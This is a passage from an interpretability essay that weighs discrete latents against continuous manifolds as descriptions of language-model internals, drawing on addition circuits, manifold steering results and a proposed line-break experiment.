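The strongest evidence for the discrete view comes from arithmetic. In March 2025, researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

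The attribution graph has two main paths. On one, broadly tuned latents combine a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a sum near 92. On the other, a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to latents for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

The researchers tested the circuit by setting groups of latents to the negative of their usual activations. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning, with 6 + 6, would suggest 92.

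The latent for 6 + 9 also fires in text that contains no sum. In one citation, it fires because the journal's volume number ends in 6 and the year before its first volume ends in 9, so the year of publication should end in 5. When the researchers replaced that latent with the one for 9 + 9, the model changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. Reading the latent as a discrete unit gave a specific prediction that held in an unfamiliar setting.

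There is also a mathematical reason for an intermediate step like this one. Before its threshold, a latent that receives the two numbers separately has an input of the form $p(a) + q(b)$. Call this $F(a,b)$. Then

$$F(1,4)+F(2,3) = F(1,3)+F(2,4).$$

If the latent fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is above twice its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be above the threshold. The latent would then fire for a sum of 4 or 6 as well as 5. A single step therefore can't produce a general "the sum is 5" latent. The model first needs units that respond to particular combinations, much as Pouget and Sejnowski's simulation needed them to produce head-centred responses. This requirement applies to MLP neurons as well as latents, so it explains why some nonlinear stage exists but doesn't show that the units in that stage are the transcoder's latents.

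Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the same skill with curves in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a generalized helix, and that this helix matters causally for addition. They propose that the models add by rotating it, which they call the "Clock" algorithm. For the last digit, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, or 5.

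The latent for 6 + 9 could be one entry in a table of such rotations. Digits have only ten values, so a table of digit sums is short, and the model doesn't need to represent anything between 6 and 7. This makes the discrete description much more attractive here than for a character count. The broadly tuned latents on the other path are a closer parallel to the count latents. Suppressing them as a group made the approximate path fail, but the last-digit path still worked. We would expect the same result from shifting a number's position along a curve.

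### Steering along the curve

If later layers use the curve, moving an activation along it should change the model's output in an orderly way. Bhalla and colleagues tried this at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For temperature, they sorted activations into 5 to 10 bins, averaged each bin, and moved the activation of a mid-range prompt in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" rose and fell smoothly.

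This path consists of straight segments between a handful of points, so it resembles the piecewise path that a family of latents would produce. The result therefore does not rule out tiles, though it does show that the region around the curve affects behaviour.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved activations from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

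Along the curve, probability moved through the intermediate answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path it often jumped between distant answers, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any of the days. This happens because a straight path can pass through points that represent no day. On a circle, for instance, a straight line between opposite points passes through the centre, where the vector has no direction.

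To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and recorded how far the steered outputs strayed from it. They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve, searching for activations that would produce it, and checking how closely those activations followed the activation curve.

| Task | Output deviation, curved path | Output deviation, straight path | $R^2$ of the path recovered from outputs | $R^2$ of the straight path |
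|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The backwards test is more impressive because the search started from the outputs and still ended near the activation curve. It was least successful for ages, the task with the most values. Wurgaft and colleagues argue from such results that positions along the curve, which they call intrinsic coordinates, are the right units for causal analysis.

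Extending these results to character counts would be a large step. The curve in these experiments represents the answer itself, four layers from the end of the model, whereas a character count is an intermediate quantity that later layers still have to compare with a width. Wurgaft and colleagues leave such quantities for future work. The fitted curve also passes close to the average for every answer, so seven separate states in a ring would give the same orderly sequence of weekdays. The alternative they tested was a straight line between two answers, but a family of tiled latents would not represent the change that way.

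Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar effect for a quantity that really is graded. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. Moving activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 to those for a mean of 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide around 500. Following the curve kept the spread closer to its original value of 100.

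Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes for means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Each probe worked well only near its own part of the curve, and the probe for 350 could be estimated from its neighbours at 300 and 400. Like the 150 count probes, these probes tile the curve at intervals the researchers chose. Sarfati and colleagues add that the directions that best read out a value differ from the directions in which its activations lie. A later layer could therefore read the curve along axes that match neither the latents' decoders nor the curve's own direction.

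### Steering with one latent

Bhalla and colleagues say that steering with one latent is often ineffective or brittle because it pushes activations off the manifold. They offer this as an explanation for earlier failures, not as a finding from their own experiments.

The geometry supports them. Suppose an activation is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, and a latent's direction is at 45 degrees. Adding the latent's unit direction once turns the activation by only 22.5 degrees and makes it 1.85 times as long. Adding 7.4 times that direction turns the activation by 40 degrees but makes it about 8 times as long, and no amount turns it the full 45. Turning the first latent down while turning the second up would keep the activation near the circle. So the argument counts against changing one member of a family alone, but a supporter of coarse coding would expect that to fail too.

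*From Directions to Regions* (2026) compared the two kinds of intervention on concepts in general. Steering Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with the centres of local regions of activations produced text that matched the intended concepts better than steering with SAE latents did. This agrees with the geometric argument, but it is only indirect evidence about tiles because the concepts weren't graded quantities.

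A latent can also fail to steer because the circuit in question doesn't use it. In May 2026, Anthropic described two latents that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar words. When a model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent was connected to later latents for web colour codes. When the model was asked for green's code, suppressing that latent changed the answer to blue's code.

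The researchers then made ten groups of similar-looking latents in which only one latent per group affected the answer, and asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to find it. Using the passages that activated each latent, it scored 0.457, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Adding the later latents each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each one promotes improved it to 0.355. These are preliminary results from a small test, but the first score is hardly better than guessing. A tuning curve also describes when a latent fires, so two latents with the same tuning curve could well have different effects. The three Haiku latents for counts of 20 to 45 would be good candidates for such a test.

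A latent with inconsistent effects may still be used by later layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output scores. They measured each change against the SAE's full reconstruction so that reconstruction error wouldn't distort it. Few latents had the same effect in every context. Effects varied especially widely for latents involved in tasks such as copying, where the right output depends on the prompt.

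Even if the model relies on a count latent, the latent's effect on the next token should depend on the line width. A count of 42 favours a line break if lines are 45 characters wide, but has little bearing on the next token if they are 120 wide. It therefore makes more sense to measure a count latent's effect on the attention of the boundary heads than on the final output.

### An experiment that could separate the views

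A useful experiment has to change what the latents indicate without changing the position along the curve, or the reverse. This is impossible on a plain circle with two active latents, because the two activations determine both coordinates. It is usually possible in six dimensions with only two or three latents active.

Choose a token with count $c$ near the end of a line, at the layer just before the boundary heads. Let $\mathbf{w}_i$ be the encoder directions of the active latents, and let $\mathbf{t}$ be a vector of length one that points along the curve toward higher counts. The experimenter adds a small vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ within the count subspace. To move along the curve by about five characters without changing the latents, it must satisfy

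$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} = 0 \ \text{ for every active latent}, \qquad \mathbf{t}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} = \|\gamma(c+5)-\gamma(c)\|.$$

To change the latents without moving along the curve, it must satisfy

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} = f_i(c+5)-f_i(c) \ \text{ for every active latent}, \qquad \mathbf{t}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} = 0.$$

In both cases, the inactive latents must stay below their thresholds. The experimenter can express any change in the probability of a line break as a number of characters by comparing it with the effect of substituting a whole count.

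| Change to the activation | Prediction if later layers use the latents | Prediction if later layers use the position on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Full step from $c$ to $c+5$ | Five more characters | Five more characters |
| Move along the curve, latents fixed | No change | Five more characters |
| Change the latents, position fixed | Five more characters | No change |
| Random change of equal length, both fixed | No change | No change |

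The experimenter can use a boundary head's weights to calculate in advance how much its score for a line of width $k$ should change, which is $\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}M\,\omega(k)$. If this number predicts the results better than either column of the table, the head reads the subspace along its own axes, and both the latents and the position on the curve are only summaries of what it reads. This seems the most likely outcome for the heads, given how attention works. The result for the final line break is harder to predict, because MLP neurons also process the count along the way. Repeating the full step with the tuned neurons held at their original activations would show how much of the effect passes through them.

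The test should also compare the latents with shifted copies of themselves. An experimenter could make the copies by sliding the whole family a few characters along the curve and recomputing the encoder directions, then repeat the test with them. If the real latents predict the line break no better than the shifted ones, their particular positions have no special role in the computation. The experiment needs a model with public weights that breaks lines well, such as Gemma-2-9B, and text with many different line widths.
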